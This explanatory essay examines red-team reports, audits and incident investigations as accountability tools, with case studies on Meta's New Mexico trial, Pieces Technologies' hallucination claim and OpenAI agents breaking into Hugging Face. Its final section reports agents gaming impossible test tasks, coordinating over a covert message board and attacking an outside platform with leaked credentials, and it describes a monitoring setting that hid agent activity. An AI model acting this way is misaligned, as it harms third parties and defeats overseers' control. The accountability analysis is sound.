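# Red-team reports and regulator audits: how they are used to hold companies accountable for deployed AI

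## What these reports are and how they lead to consequences

Red-team reports, audits and incident investigations describe how an AI system behaves and how the organisation behind it has handled the risks. When something goes wrong, courts, regulators, journalists and customers use them to find out what the company knew, what it tested and what it did with the results. For example, a chatbot may have given a child sexual material, or a lender's scoring software may have turned down one group of applicants more often than another. Some of these documents exist before the harm, because the company tested its own product or a law required regular checks. Others are ordered afterwards by a regulator or the company's board.

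The developer that builds an AI system and the deployer that puts it to use may both have to answer for it. A bank that buys a scoring model from a software firm is a deployer, while a company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both a developer and a deployer. A regulator is a public body with legal power over a sector or activity, such as road vehicles, lending or online platforms.

### Three kinds of report

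A red-team report records attempts to make an AI system fail, including the methods testers used and the failures they found. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In American Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to probe classified computer systems. Testers of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) do most of their attacking at a keyboard. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They summarise the usual exercise in four steps: gather critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse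 the evidence to fix the fault and test later models.

A red-team report records what testers typed into an AI system and what it produced in response. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, gives the example of a social media platform that is about to add a chatbot that generates images and audio and that children are likely to use. The red team researches how other chatbots came to produce pornographic material, asks civil society groups how children encounter it, and writes prompts based on what it learns. If the team finds that misspelling a word gets a request past the filter, the platform can extend its list of prohibited prompts.

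An audit checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in findings or a formal conclusion, called an audit opinion. For example, an accountant might compare a charity's books with the accounting rules and sign a statement that they comply. If the auditor declines to reach a conclusion on some point, perhaps because there isn't enough evidence, they issue a disclaimer of opinion.

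Writers on AI use the word "audit" in a narrow and a wide sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it to mean rigorous checking of the most advanced AI companies by a third party with deep access to non-public information. The paper held that, as of January 2026, auditing in this sense did not yet exist. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) also includes tests that need no inside access. These tests grew out of studies of discrimination in which two testers who differ only in ethnicity approach the same landlord and compare how he treats them. Since 2014, researchers have proposed sending real or simulated users to an algorithm in the same way. The wider sense matters in practice because a campaign group can run these tests without the company's help.

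An incident investigation examines how and why a failure happened. When a lift drops two floors, for example, an engineer reads the maintenance log, inspects the brake and talks to the caretaker. Such investigations are recent in AI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes one from July and August 2026, when the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices after the company's internal models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

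A red team starts with the system and looks for whatever breaks, an auditor starts with a rule, and an investigator starts with an event. A single project can combine these approaches. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming part of the software that the AI company Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, to find out whether the company's safeguards worked, as an auditor would. Brundage and colleagues recommend putting adversarial testing at the core of any audit that deals with misuse or security.

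### What a full report contains

A red-team report is made up of individual findings. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a testing platform that records, for each finding, a severity grade from "critical" down to "info", a score between 0 and 1 for how completely the system complied with the attacker's goal, the prompt and response, the attack method, and a link to the whole conversation. Testers make many such attempts, and the failure rate is the share in which the system did something it should not.

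Readers need more than the findings. Brundage and colleagues say an audit report should state its scope (with any exclusions and the reasons for them), the auditor's level of confidence, the conclusions and reservations, the reasoning, and recommendations. The same headings work for all three kinds of report, though the contents differ.

| Part | Red-team report | Audit | Incident investigation |
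|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | The model or product under attack, with its filters and settings | The system or organisation, and the period under review | The system as it stood when it failed |
| Scope | The harms the testers looked for | The duties or claims under review, and any exclusions | The event, its dates and the questions to settle |
| Criteria | What counts as a failed response | A law, a standard or the company's own promises | The rules and procedures in force at the time |
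| Access | The public product, or a version with fewer safeguards | Documents, staff, internal data | Logs, staff, the system itself |
| Method | Instructions, prompts, number of attempts, scoring | Samples, tests, interviews | Timeline, log analysis, interviews |
| Findings and severity | Failures, graded, with examples | Compliance point by point, and the opinion | Causes, the extent of the harm, and who knew what |
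| Limitations | Harms, languages and uses that nobody tried | Evidence the auditor could not get | Missing records and open questions |
| Remedies | Fixes and a retest | Recommendations | Changes to prevent a repeat |
| Company's response | Which faults it repaired and which it left | Which recommendations it accepts | Corrections, objections, promises |

The audit's scope, in the first row, can decide who gets the blame. In *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, Neumann and Singh imagine an employee telling a workplace support chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and a language model from another supplier writes the reply. The passing complaint ends up as a formal report on file, though each part might do well when tested alone.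 Neumann and Singh argue that an audit of one component misses such combined effects, while an audit of the finished product shows the bad outcome but not how it came about. Unless the scope covers the whole chain, the developer and deployer can each blame the other.

Published reports tend to give the least detail about their methods. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes a technical annex with the prompts, supporting software and scoring criteria, so that others can repeat the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting checklist for tests of whether AI could help with chemical or biological weapons, includes basic details such as how the testers scored the answers and how well humans did. Practice at the end of 2025 fell short of these standards. Brundage and colleagues found public reporting on outside tests of leading AI systems sparse and inconsistent,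 and some developers did not even name the evaluators.

### Who orders a report and who reads it

The commissioning party orders a report, sets its terms and usually pays for it. This is often the developer, before a launch or after a scandal. A deployer may order a report on a product it is about to buy. A regulator can order a report or send its own staff, a court can appoint an expert, and a campaign group can test a product from outside and publish what it finds.

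Who commissions the work affects what the testers may see and do. According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), cybersecurity red teams agree on goals, rules of engagement and reporting duties with the host organisation before testing, but AI red-teaming has been slow to adopt this practice. Companies' terms of use can deter honest testing by outsiders who have no such agreement, because they fear losing their accounts or facing legal action. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose "safe harbours", legal protection for good-faith testers who follow set rules.

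Different readers may see very different versions of a report. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and senior executives, and in some cases to regulators. Other staff and government bodies would get a lightly redacted version, and the public would get a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Charnock and colleagues describe a range of options for the public, from no disclosure, to a statement that a review took place, to a detailed report. They favour detailed reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator controlling the text and the developer allowed only to redact sensitive material. Legal privilege, which keeps certain communications with lawyers and work done for them from the other side in a dispute, can restrict access further.

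### From a report to a consequence

A damning report does not lead to consequences by itself. To explain why, much of the writing on AI accountability draws on *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European Union institutions by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an inspector or a journalist. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Publishing test results therefore makes a company transparent but not accountable, because it doesn't put anyone in particular in a position to question the company.

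Scholars disagree about how much weight to put on consequences. Bovens notes that some would be content with reporting and debate, but he sides with those who require that sanctions be possible, even if the forum doesn't impose one. Kun, who applies the scheme to AI, argues that there is no accountability without a sanction. He also adds a final step, changing the AI system itself, because he sees punishment as only a means to better future conduct. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds a third party, the public, with courts as the usual arbiter, because dealings between a company and a regulator can leave out the people the system harmed.

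The body that judges an organization's conduct can be different from the one that punishes it. Bovens gives the example of an ombudsman or audit office, which can expose waste but relies on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Most AI testers likewise cannot fine anyone, so their findings lead to consequences only if they reach someone who can act on them.

The most immediate consequence of a report is that the company fixes the faults it describes. Staff rank the faults by risk, fix them and check that the fixes have not caused new ones. Majumdar and colleagues write that without this follow-through, red-teaming is "merely a performative exercise". If the responsible manager does nothing, an evaluator who has an agreed right to escalate can take the matter to the board or, in the strongest arrangement Charnock and colleagues discuss, to the government.

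Outside the company, how a report leads to consequences depends on the law. A regulator can order a company to change or withdraw a system and can often fine it. It may also settle by consent order, in which the company accepts binding duties, often without admitting fault. Where a business needs a licence, the authority can suspend or revoke it, which can be worse than any fine for a firm with a single product. In a lawsuit for damages, a report can show that the company knew of a danger before the injury. It can also help the defence. Brundage and colleagues say one attraction of audits is that they document reasonable care at the time of the decision.

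Some consequences don't require legal power. Bovens mentions ministers who resign and officials who must explain themselves in front of television cameras. He also cites Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose career collapsed amid publicity about alleged nepotism. An executive can similarly lose a job over a document, even when no law has been broken.

Bovens also names two complications that AI makes worse. The "problem of many hands" is that so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. Courts and regulators often respond by holding the organisation liable as a whole, but with AI those people may work for several companies. The "problem of many eyes" is that one actor answers to several forums that apply different standards. A report that satisfies a vehicle regulator may be of little use to a securities regulator who wants to know whether investors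 were told the truth.

### Two doubts

Critics of these reports worry first about how much control companies have over them. Brundage and colleagues write that outside assessments in the AI industry that draw on non-public information mostly take place under confidential, one-off contracts, and that developers can heavily influence their timing, scope and publication. Evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Financial auditing still has the same weakness after a century of practice. In the collapses of Enron and Wirecard, the auditors earned much of their income from a few large clients. Banning fees that depend on the result helps only a little, because an auditor can still guess that a company won't hire it again after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between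 auditor and company, standard contracts, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors.

However, a tester with no ties to the company can't see its internal systems. In its work at Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting relabelled an agent's activity so that the monitoring missed it entirely. METR said some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to spot without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure, and a tester with only the public product could not have looked for them. It is therefore better to ask whether the company could veto a commissioned report's topics, evidence, wording or date.

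The other doubt is about reports that find nothing wrong. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result of an exercise depends on the instructions testers receive. They reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to several hundred words of rules. They then took five real sets of instructions, from organisations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, and had a language model rewrite each one for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version. The researchers sent every prompt to five AI models, making 22,500 attacks in total, and another AI judged whether each attack had worked.

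Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. Including definitions of harm was associated with a lower success rate, 15.1% against 18.7%. Attacks on one well-guarded model succeeded 13.9% of the time when the instructions asked only for "physical harm", and about 5% when they named loss of life or the manufacture of ricin. The attackers in the simulation were AI models, a single AI did all the judging, and the figures for examples and definitions may partly reflect other differences among the five original texts. But the main patterns held when Feffer and colleagues used a leading commercial model as attacker and as target. They conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed", which limits what a clean report can show.

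A test can also miss a harm it was designed to detect. Charnock and colleagues cite a model that Anthropic nicknamed "Hacker-Opus". Anthropic's automated tests did not detect severe misalignment in it, meaning a marked tendency to pursue aims its makers did not intend, yet the model was strongly inclined to join in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Developers also update their systems constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They describe an "expectations gap" familiar from accounting, where the public takes an audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, though auditors promise much less. A company can exploit that gap by truthfully announcing that its system passed.

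### Four questions

These reports still have value, but readers need to know more than the verdict. They can learn the rest by asking four questions.

- **Who ordered the report?** The contract or the legal order will usually show who chose the subject and the dates, who paid, and who had the right to publish or to cut.
- **What could its authors see?** Testers with a public chatbot, auditors with selected documents and investigators with raw logs can all write "we found no evidence", and the words mean something different each time.
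- **Who read it?** A frank report that stays with the company's lawyers may bring about less than a thin one on a regulator's desk. It also matters whether the readers got the whole text or a summary.
- **What followed?** Fines and resignations are easy to find. Repairs are harder to trace, and so is the effect that Bovens calls anticipation, when organisations change their conduct beforehand because they expect a bad judgement.

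## Meta and Pieces: a company's own test results as evidence

In February 2026, New Mexico's expert witness presented Meta's own red-team results to a jury in Santa Fe as evidence against the company. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had run the exercise on its chatbot technology. In Texas in 2024, the result at issue was instead an extremely low error rate advertised by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company that sells AI software to hospitals. The state's attorney general thought the figure was probably wrong. Both states sued or threatened to sue under consumer protection law, which punishes companies for misleading the public.

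### What Meta's testers found

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta on 5 December 2023, accusing it of giving child predators a "breeding ground" on Facebook and Instagram and of misleading users about the danger. One of the state's experts was Damon McCoy, a computer scientist at New York University. Hughes (2026), in *Meta 'shipped' products without proper testing, expert says in New Mexico trial*, reported that McCoy testified on 16 February that, according to internal documents, Meta had released its chatbots and Reels, its short-video feature, without testing them properly.

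Those documents included a red-team report dated 6 June 2025. Meta's testers had tried to make a chatbot produce forbidden material. They succeeded in 66.8% of attempts on child sexual exploitation, 63.6% on sex-related crime, violent crime and hate, and 54.8% on suicide and self-harm.

The tests counted violations of Meta's content policies, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, an announcement from McCoy's engineering school. A response could therefore fail without breaking any law. The 66.8% is a share of test attempts, not a measure of how many children saw such material or how often it came up in ordinary conversations. The second figure also combines three subjects, so the chatbot may have done far worse on one than on the others.

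The state treated the report as further proof that Meta had offered chatbots to teenagers without making them safe. Meta replied that these results were why it never released the tested product. Axios called the product unreleased in its headline, *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

If Meta is right, the exercise worked as red-teaming should, because testers found a serious fault and the company stopped the launch. But Meta had already released other chatbots, its AI companions, in early 2024, more than a year before the report. If those shared a model and filters with the unreleased product, something teenagers could already use may have had the same faults. Settling this would require knowing which version the testers attacked and how much of it was already in public use, which the percentages alone don't show.

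Internal emails and messages that the state obtained, which became public in a court filing in January 2026, show more about what Meta's staff knew when the companions came out. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) quotes Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, who wrote in January 2024 that creating under-18 romantic AIs for adults was not "advisable or defensible". In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could switch the chatbots off, and that the leaders of the AI team had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

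Meta accused the state of selecting documents to suit its case. None of the cited messages came from Zuckerberg, and one reported that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers and stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. The messages are therefore second-hand evidence of his decisions, but better evidence that safety staff objected. They date from around the time of the release, while the red-team report dates from the following year.

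### A verdict about social media

Before the trial, Meta asked the judge to bar any mention of chatbots. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor quoted in Wired's *Meta Seeks to Bar Mentions of Mental Health* (2026), called this request "quite aggressive", but said there might be a specific reason for it. Chatbots came up anyway, but they were a small part of the case. The state had filed its complaint before Meta released the companions and 18 months before the red-team report existed.

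Most of the evidence concerned Facebook and Instagram. Duffy (2026), in *Meta is accused of enabling child sexual exploitation*, reports that investigators set up accounts posing as children, and that three men who allegedly solicited the supposed children for sex were arrested in May 2024. Jurors also heard from Meta executives, former employees, psychiatrists and teachers. According to Newsday (2026), they considered whether Zuckerberg and two other executives had misled users with specific statements about safety. They also considered Meta's failure to enforce its ban on users under 13, how its algorithms promote harmful content, and posts about teenage suicide.

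On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had wilfully broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act and set a penalty of $375 million. There were two claims, one for unfair or deceptive practices and one for "unconscionable" practices, meaning that the company took unfair advantage of children's inexperience. The jury counted 37,500 violations under each and imposed the maximum of $5,000 per violation:

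2 × 37,500 × $5,000 = $375 million.

The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or who would have stayed away if someone had. Test failures played no part in this count. The state put the number at 208,700, the average number of teenage users, which would have made the penalty about $2.09 billion. Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability*, report that Meta complained that the request had blindsided it. One juror, Linda Payton, later said the jury compromised on the number of teenagers but thought each child was worth the maximum penalty.

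Juries don't publish their reasons, so the red-team figures may still have influenced some jurors. *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026), from McCoy's own research centre, the NYU Center for Cybersecurity, goes further and credits him and an affiliated centre with "critical research-based evidence" for the verdict. But that claim comes from colleagues with an interest in his success, and it covers all of his evidence, including extensive testimony about addictive design. Nothing in the public record links the $375 million to the chatbot tests.

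### The judge's ruling

Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second phase without a jury, over three weeks in May. He had to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that the general public shares. Traditional examples are polluted rivers and blocked roads. In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), issued on 6 August, Biedscheid found that it had. Meta's own lawyers had compared the platforms to a factory, and he adopted the comparison, treating the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the factory's pollution.

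Biedscheid relied on Meta's internal research, but the red-team report does not appear in the ruling. The tests he cited concerned products already in use. In June 2019 Meta examined inappropriate contact with children on Instagram and found that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. An internal presentation from 2022 estimated that 18.3% of teenage users showed signs of problematic use. Biedscheid cited McCoy only on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, which Meta's staff had considered "addictive-like".

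These older studies were easier to use in court than the red-team report. They described what Meta's systems were doing to real users, so the state didn't need to show that a test version matched the product on sale.

The three-paragraph section on chatbots rests partly on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, about how adults and adolescents can misuse Meta's chatbots. Biedscheid also noted that Meta had spent much of the trial explaining how teenagers get round its age checks, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that they used chatbots in ways it had not intended. He held that such misuse was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". Meta must now prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with its chatbots, and stop adults there from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

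The order also requires Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. Biedscheid cut the state's proposed 15-year programme to five years and reduced the sum further because other social media companies share the blame. He refused to order changes to the recommendation algorithm, infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because of the First Amendment and Section 230, the federal law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

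Biedscheid also refused to appoint a child safety monitor, in effect a standing auditor, because the state's proposal was too vague about what the monitor would check and against what standard. Using the factory comparison, he wrote that the monitor would have chosen both which pollutants to measure and what level was acceptable. Instead of being monitored, Meta must file reports with the court every June and December on its own compliance. The state may ask any agency or outside body to review them, and Biedscheid may still appoint a monitor if one requirement keeps causing disputes.

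Self-reporting is a weak arrangement for a company that has just lost a case about misleading the public, and the ruling contains an example of the problem. Meta regularly publishes figures on how much content breaks its rules. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, testified that these figures measure the company's "own ability to detect problems", not how common the problems are. If a company's software misses half of the harmful posts, a count of the posts it catches will look reassuring. Biedscheid concluded that the reports were hard to find and did not sufficiently inform the public of the risks.

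Meta said it would appeal. Torrez, who puts the two awards at $942 million combined, expects the appeal to take "months, if not years", according to KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026). A separate New Mexico case, about privacy and content moderation on Facebook, led to a $25 billion order against Meta in October 2026.

### How a court gets hold of internal tests

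American civil lawsuits include a stage called discovery, in which each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A state suing a chatbot company might ask for every safety test of the chatbot since a certain date. The company must search its files and hand over what it finds, except anything it claims is privileged. If the state disputes that claim, a judge decides. The state's lawyers can then question employees under oath about the documents and have an expert review them. Courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for a party's own statements when its opponent offers them, so a jury can usually see a red-team report by a company's employees. Many attorneys general can also demand documents before they sue.

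Two legal protections matter for tests. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for legal advice. It does not cover the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), so an engineer can't hide a failed test by emailing it to the legal department. The work-product rule covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A judge can still order the company to hand over the factual parts if the other side badly needs them and can't reasonably get the same information elsewhere.

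Ordinary red-teaming fits neither rule well, because a company that tests a chatbot before launch mainly wants to find out whether it works. The closest precedents come from investigations of data breaches. After hackers broke into Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to write a report. A federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers suing it. The judge concluded that Mandiant, which already worked for the bank, would have produced much the same report without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with regulators and dozens of employees. The retailer Target had run two investigations of its own breach, one for ordinary business purposes and one for its lawyers, and in 2015 a court let it keep most of the second one private.

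AI companies can learn from these cases to have lawyers commission the most sensitive tests, limit who reads the reports and separate this work from routine checks. That improves the odds of keeping a report secret, but it also keeps the findings from engineers who could use them. A company that wants credit for its tests must also usually disclose them. Meta's best argument about the June 2025 report was that the results had stopped a launch, which it could hardly argue while withholding them.

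Disclosure may punish the companies that look hardest for faults. A company that never measures how often its chatbot sexualises children has no figure like Meta's 66.8% for an opposing lawyer to read out. Staff may also learn to report bad news by phone, soften their wording or avoid some questions. There is some evidence of this at Meta. In a separate lawsuit by the District of Columbia over harm to teenagers, a judge held in October 2025 that legal privilege did not protect certain communications in which Meta's lawyers advised researchers to limit what they recorded. Meta called the communications routine legal discussions and denied that anyone had deleted findings.

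Some courts have tried to solve the problem with a privilege for honest self-criticism. A federal court in Washington used this reasoning in 1970 to protect a hospital's internal reviews of patient care. Most courts have been reluctant to extend the privilege because it would let companies hide the best evidence of what they knew.

The New Mexico case suggests that avoiding tests is not a safe strategy either. McCoy complained that Meta had tested too little before release, and the lack of a report would have supported that complaint. The emails from safety staff would still have existed. Jurors may be harsher on a company that didn't test than on one that tested and acted on the results. The greater danger is probably that companies keep testing but write vaguer reports, with fewer frank comments about severity and fewer names of the people who were told. A law can counter this by giving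 companies some legal benefit for testing themselves, and a company under suspicion can publish its findings, as the robotaxi company Cruise did with a law firm's report on its conduct after a 2023 crash.

### Pieces and its one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies makes software that summarises patients' records and drafts notes for hospital staff. Language models sometimes invent facts, or "hallucinate", and in a hospital an invented allergy or wrong dose could kill someone. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office alleged that the advertised rate was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data.

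The settlement was an "assurance of voluntary compliance", in which a company makes promises to the state without admitting that it broke the law. Pieces denied wrongdoing, stood by its figure and paid no penalty. If it advertises such a rate, it must either explain clearly what the rate means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor and keep its marketing in line with the auditor's findings. It must also tell customers about known harmful uses and limitations of its products. These duties last five years.

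Those terms go to the right place, since the advertised figure means little without an account of the method. Suppose that reviewers read *n* notes and find no severe error, and that the true rate is *p*. If errors occur independently, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, known as the 95% upper bound. For small *p* the solution is very close to

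*p* = 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hospital that checks 1,000 notes and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. After 10,000 clean notes the bound is 3 in 10,000, which is still 30 times the rate Pieces advertised. Getting the bound down to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 notes without a single severe error, and any errors push the requirement up:

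| Severe errors found | Notes needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 300,000 |
| 1 | about 474,000 |
| 2 | about 630,000 |

If a clinician needs five minutes to compare a note with the patient's record, 300,000 notes take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A company could use software to flag suspicious notes for human review, but then the result depends on how many errors the software misses. If the reviewers or the software catch only 80% of severe errors, the company needs 375,000 clean notes instead of 300,000.

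The sample also has to resemble the notes that hospitals will produce. Errors may cluster in intensive care, in unusually long records or at one hospital that formats its data differently, and 300,000 routine notes would provide little evidence about those cases. Definitions matter just as much, because a company can lower its reported rate by classing fewer mistakes as severe or by counting errors per sentence. If a note has 20 sentences, one error per 100,000 sentences is one per 5,000 notes.

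None of this proves that Pieces was wrong. A product might make severe errors that rarely, and a company with enough data could show it. But a buyer who sees "less than 1 per 100,000" should ask how many notes someone checked, who checked them and what they counted as severe. A few thousand notes can't support the claim, even if every one was perfect.

### Why 66.8% is a different kind of number

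The Pieces figure was supposed to describe ordinary use, while Meta's described attempts to cause a failure. The two percentages differ by a factor of more than 66,000, but that doesn't show how the products compare. Red-teamers choose inputs that are likely to cause failures, so they expect to see them more often than an ordinary user would.

To estimate from a red-team result how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, a company also needs data on how often users do what the testers did. If one conversation in 10,000 resembles the attempts in Meta's child exploitation tests, and the chatbot fails in 66.8% of those conversations, as it did in the tests, there would be about 7 failures per 100,000 conversations. If one conversation in 100 resembles them, there would be 668. The red-team result would be the same in both cases.

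Even the 66.8% may not carry over to real use, because teenagers don't write prompts the way testers do. Some would give up sooner, while others would try for hours. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, so a persistent user can be likely to get through even when the failure rate per attempt is low.

Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. One team counts an attack as successful if any of many attempts works, and another allows only one attempt. Teams also use different prompts and different judges of what counts as harmful. Two such percentages can't show which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Feffer and colleagues' simulation showed that even the wording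 of the testers' instructions can change the rate.

In Meta's report, the chatbot failed more often on child sexual exploitation (66.8%) than on suicide and self-harm (54.8%), but this may only mean that the testers wrote better attacks on the first subject. For the same reason, a rival company with a 20% failure rate on its own tests would not have shown that its chatbot was safer than Meta's.

Comparisons between tests are more reliable when the testers keep the method fixed. If Meta had repaired the chatbot, rerun the same prompts with the same scoring and found a 5% failure rate, it would have had good evidence that the repair worked against those prompts. To find out whether it also worked against others, the testers would have to write new prompts that the engineers had not seen.

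## OpenAI and Hugging Face: an outside investigation of an AI incident

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate without a lawsuit, whereas New Mexico had to sue Meta before it could read the company's test results. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI realised that its own AI agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, and within ten days the researchers were at work in its offices. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands and using tools over many steps. The researchers published a long and often unflattering account of what the agents did. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, agreed the questions in advance, and could remove anything that wasn't already public.

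### The attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. To measure the most its models could do, it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work, so the models were "operating under reduced safeguards" (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*). It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone, cut off from the internet.

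Some of the tasks could not be solved by the permitted route. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July one agent began leaving messages in a storage system that the others could also reach. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used it as a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, using login credentials that the platform's users had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of its production systems and copied internal data and private code.

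All or nearly all of these agents came from the test run. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly sold model, running without its usual hacking filters. The failure therefore happened in OpenAI's own lab and could not be blamed on customer misuse.

Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether the attacker had reached its data. Two days later, an alarm went off on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

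### What OpenAI asked the investigators

OpenAI (2026) announced the outside assessment on 29 July, in an update to its first public notice. The assessors' report appeared four weeks later, on the same day as OpenAI's own. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their work in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a non-profit evaluation group. Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on contract with METR, is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control.

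They agreed seven questions with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them in use outside tests?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take steps to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

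The first six questions resemble ones METR had proposed for such inquiries in a blog post the day before. OpenAI requested the seventh. It is a fair question, but its answer was the most likely to help the company, since other people wrote ExploitGym and the impossible tasks were their mistake. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the test did contribute. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken in the required way.

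All seven questions concern the agents. None asks what OpenAI's employees knew, when they knew it, or what they did about it. The agreed scope also left out:

- earlier incidents during training, where agents had used improvised message boards since May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after 13 July
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the agents got into the systems they attacked
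- how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
- OpenAI's own investigation and the remedies it planned.

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, explaining that an agent first gained administrator control of the storage system on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and almost everything else they read dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) therefore gives the period as 7 to 13 July.

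### Money, access and the right to cut

METR does not take payment from companies for such assessments, and it took none for this one. OpenAI did give the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data, and they estimate that they used about $400,000 worth. All of this went on the analysis, and METR had other funding. Its website lists about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August. But METR did depend on OpenAI for access, since the company decided which data the investigators received, how fast they could process it and whether they could come back.

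The outside investigators could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask for data and often got it. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out the most direct way to find out why a model misbehaved, which is to put it in the same situation again and change one thing at a time.

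OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The first page therefore carries a "redaction summary statement", which says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing "that was important to our conclusions". If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the investigators mention the gap, they could not honestly have printed that statement, and its absence would have warned readers.

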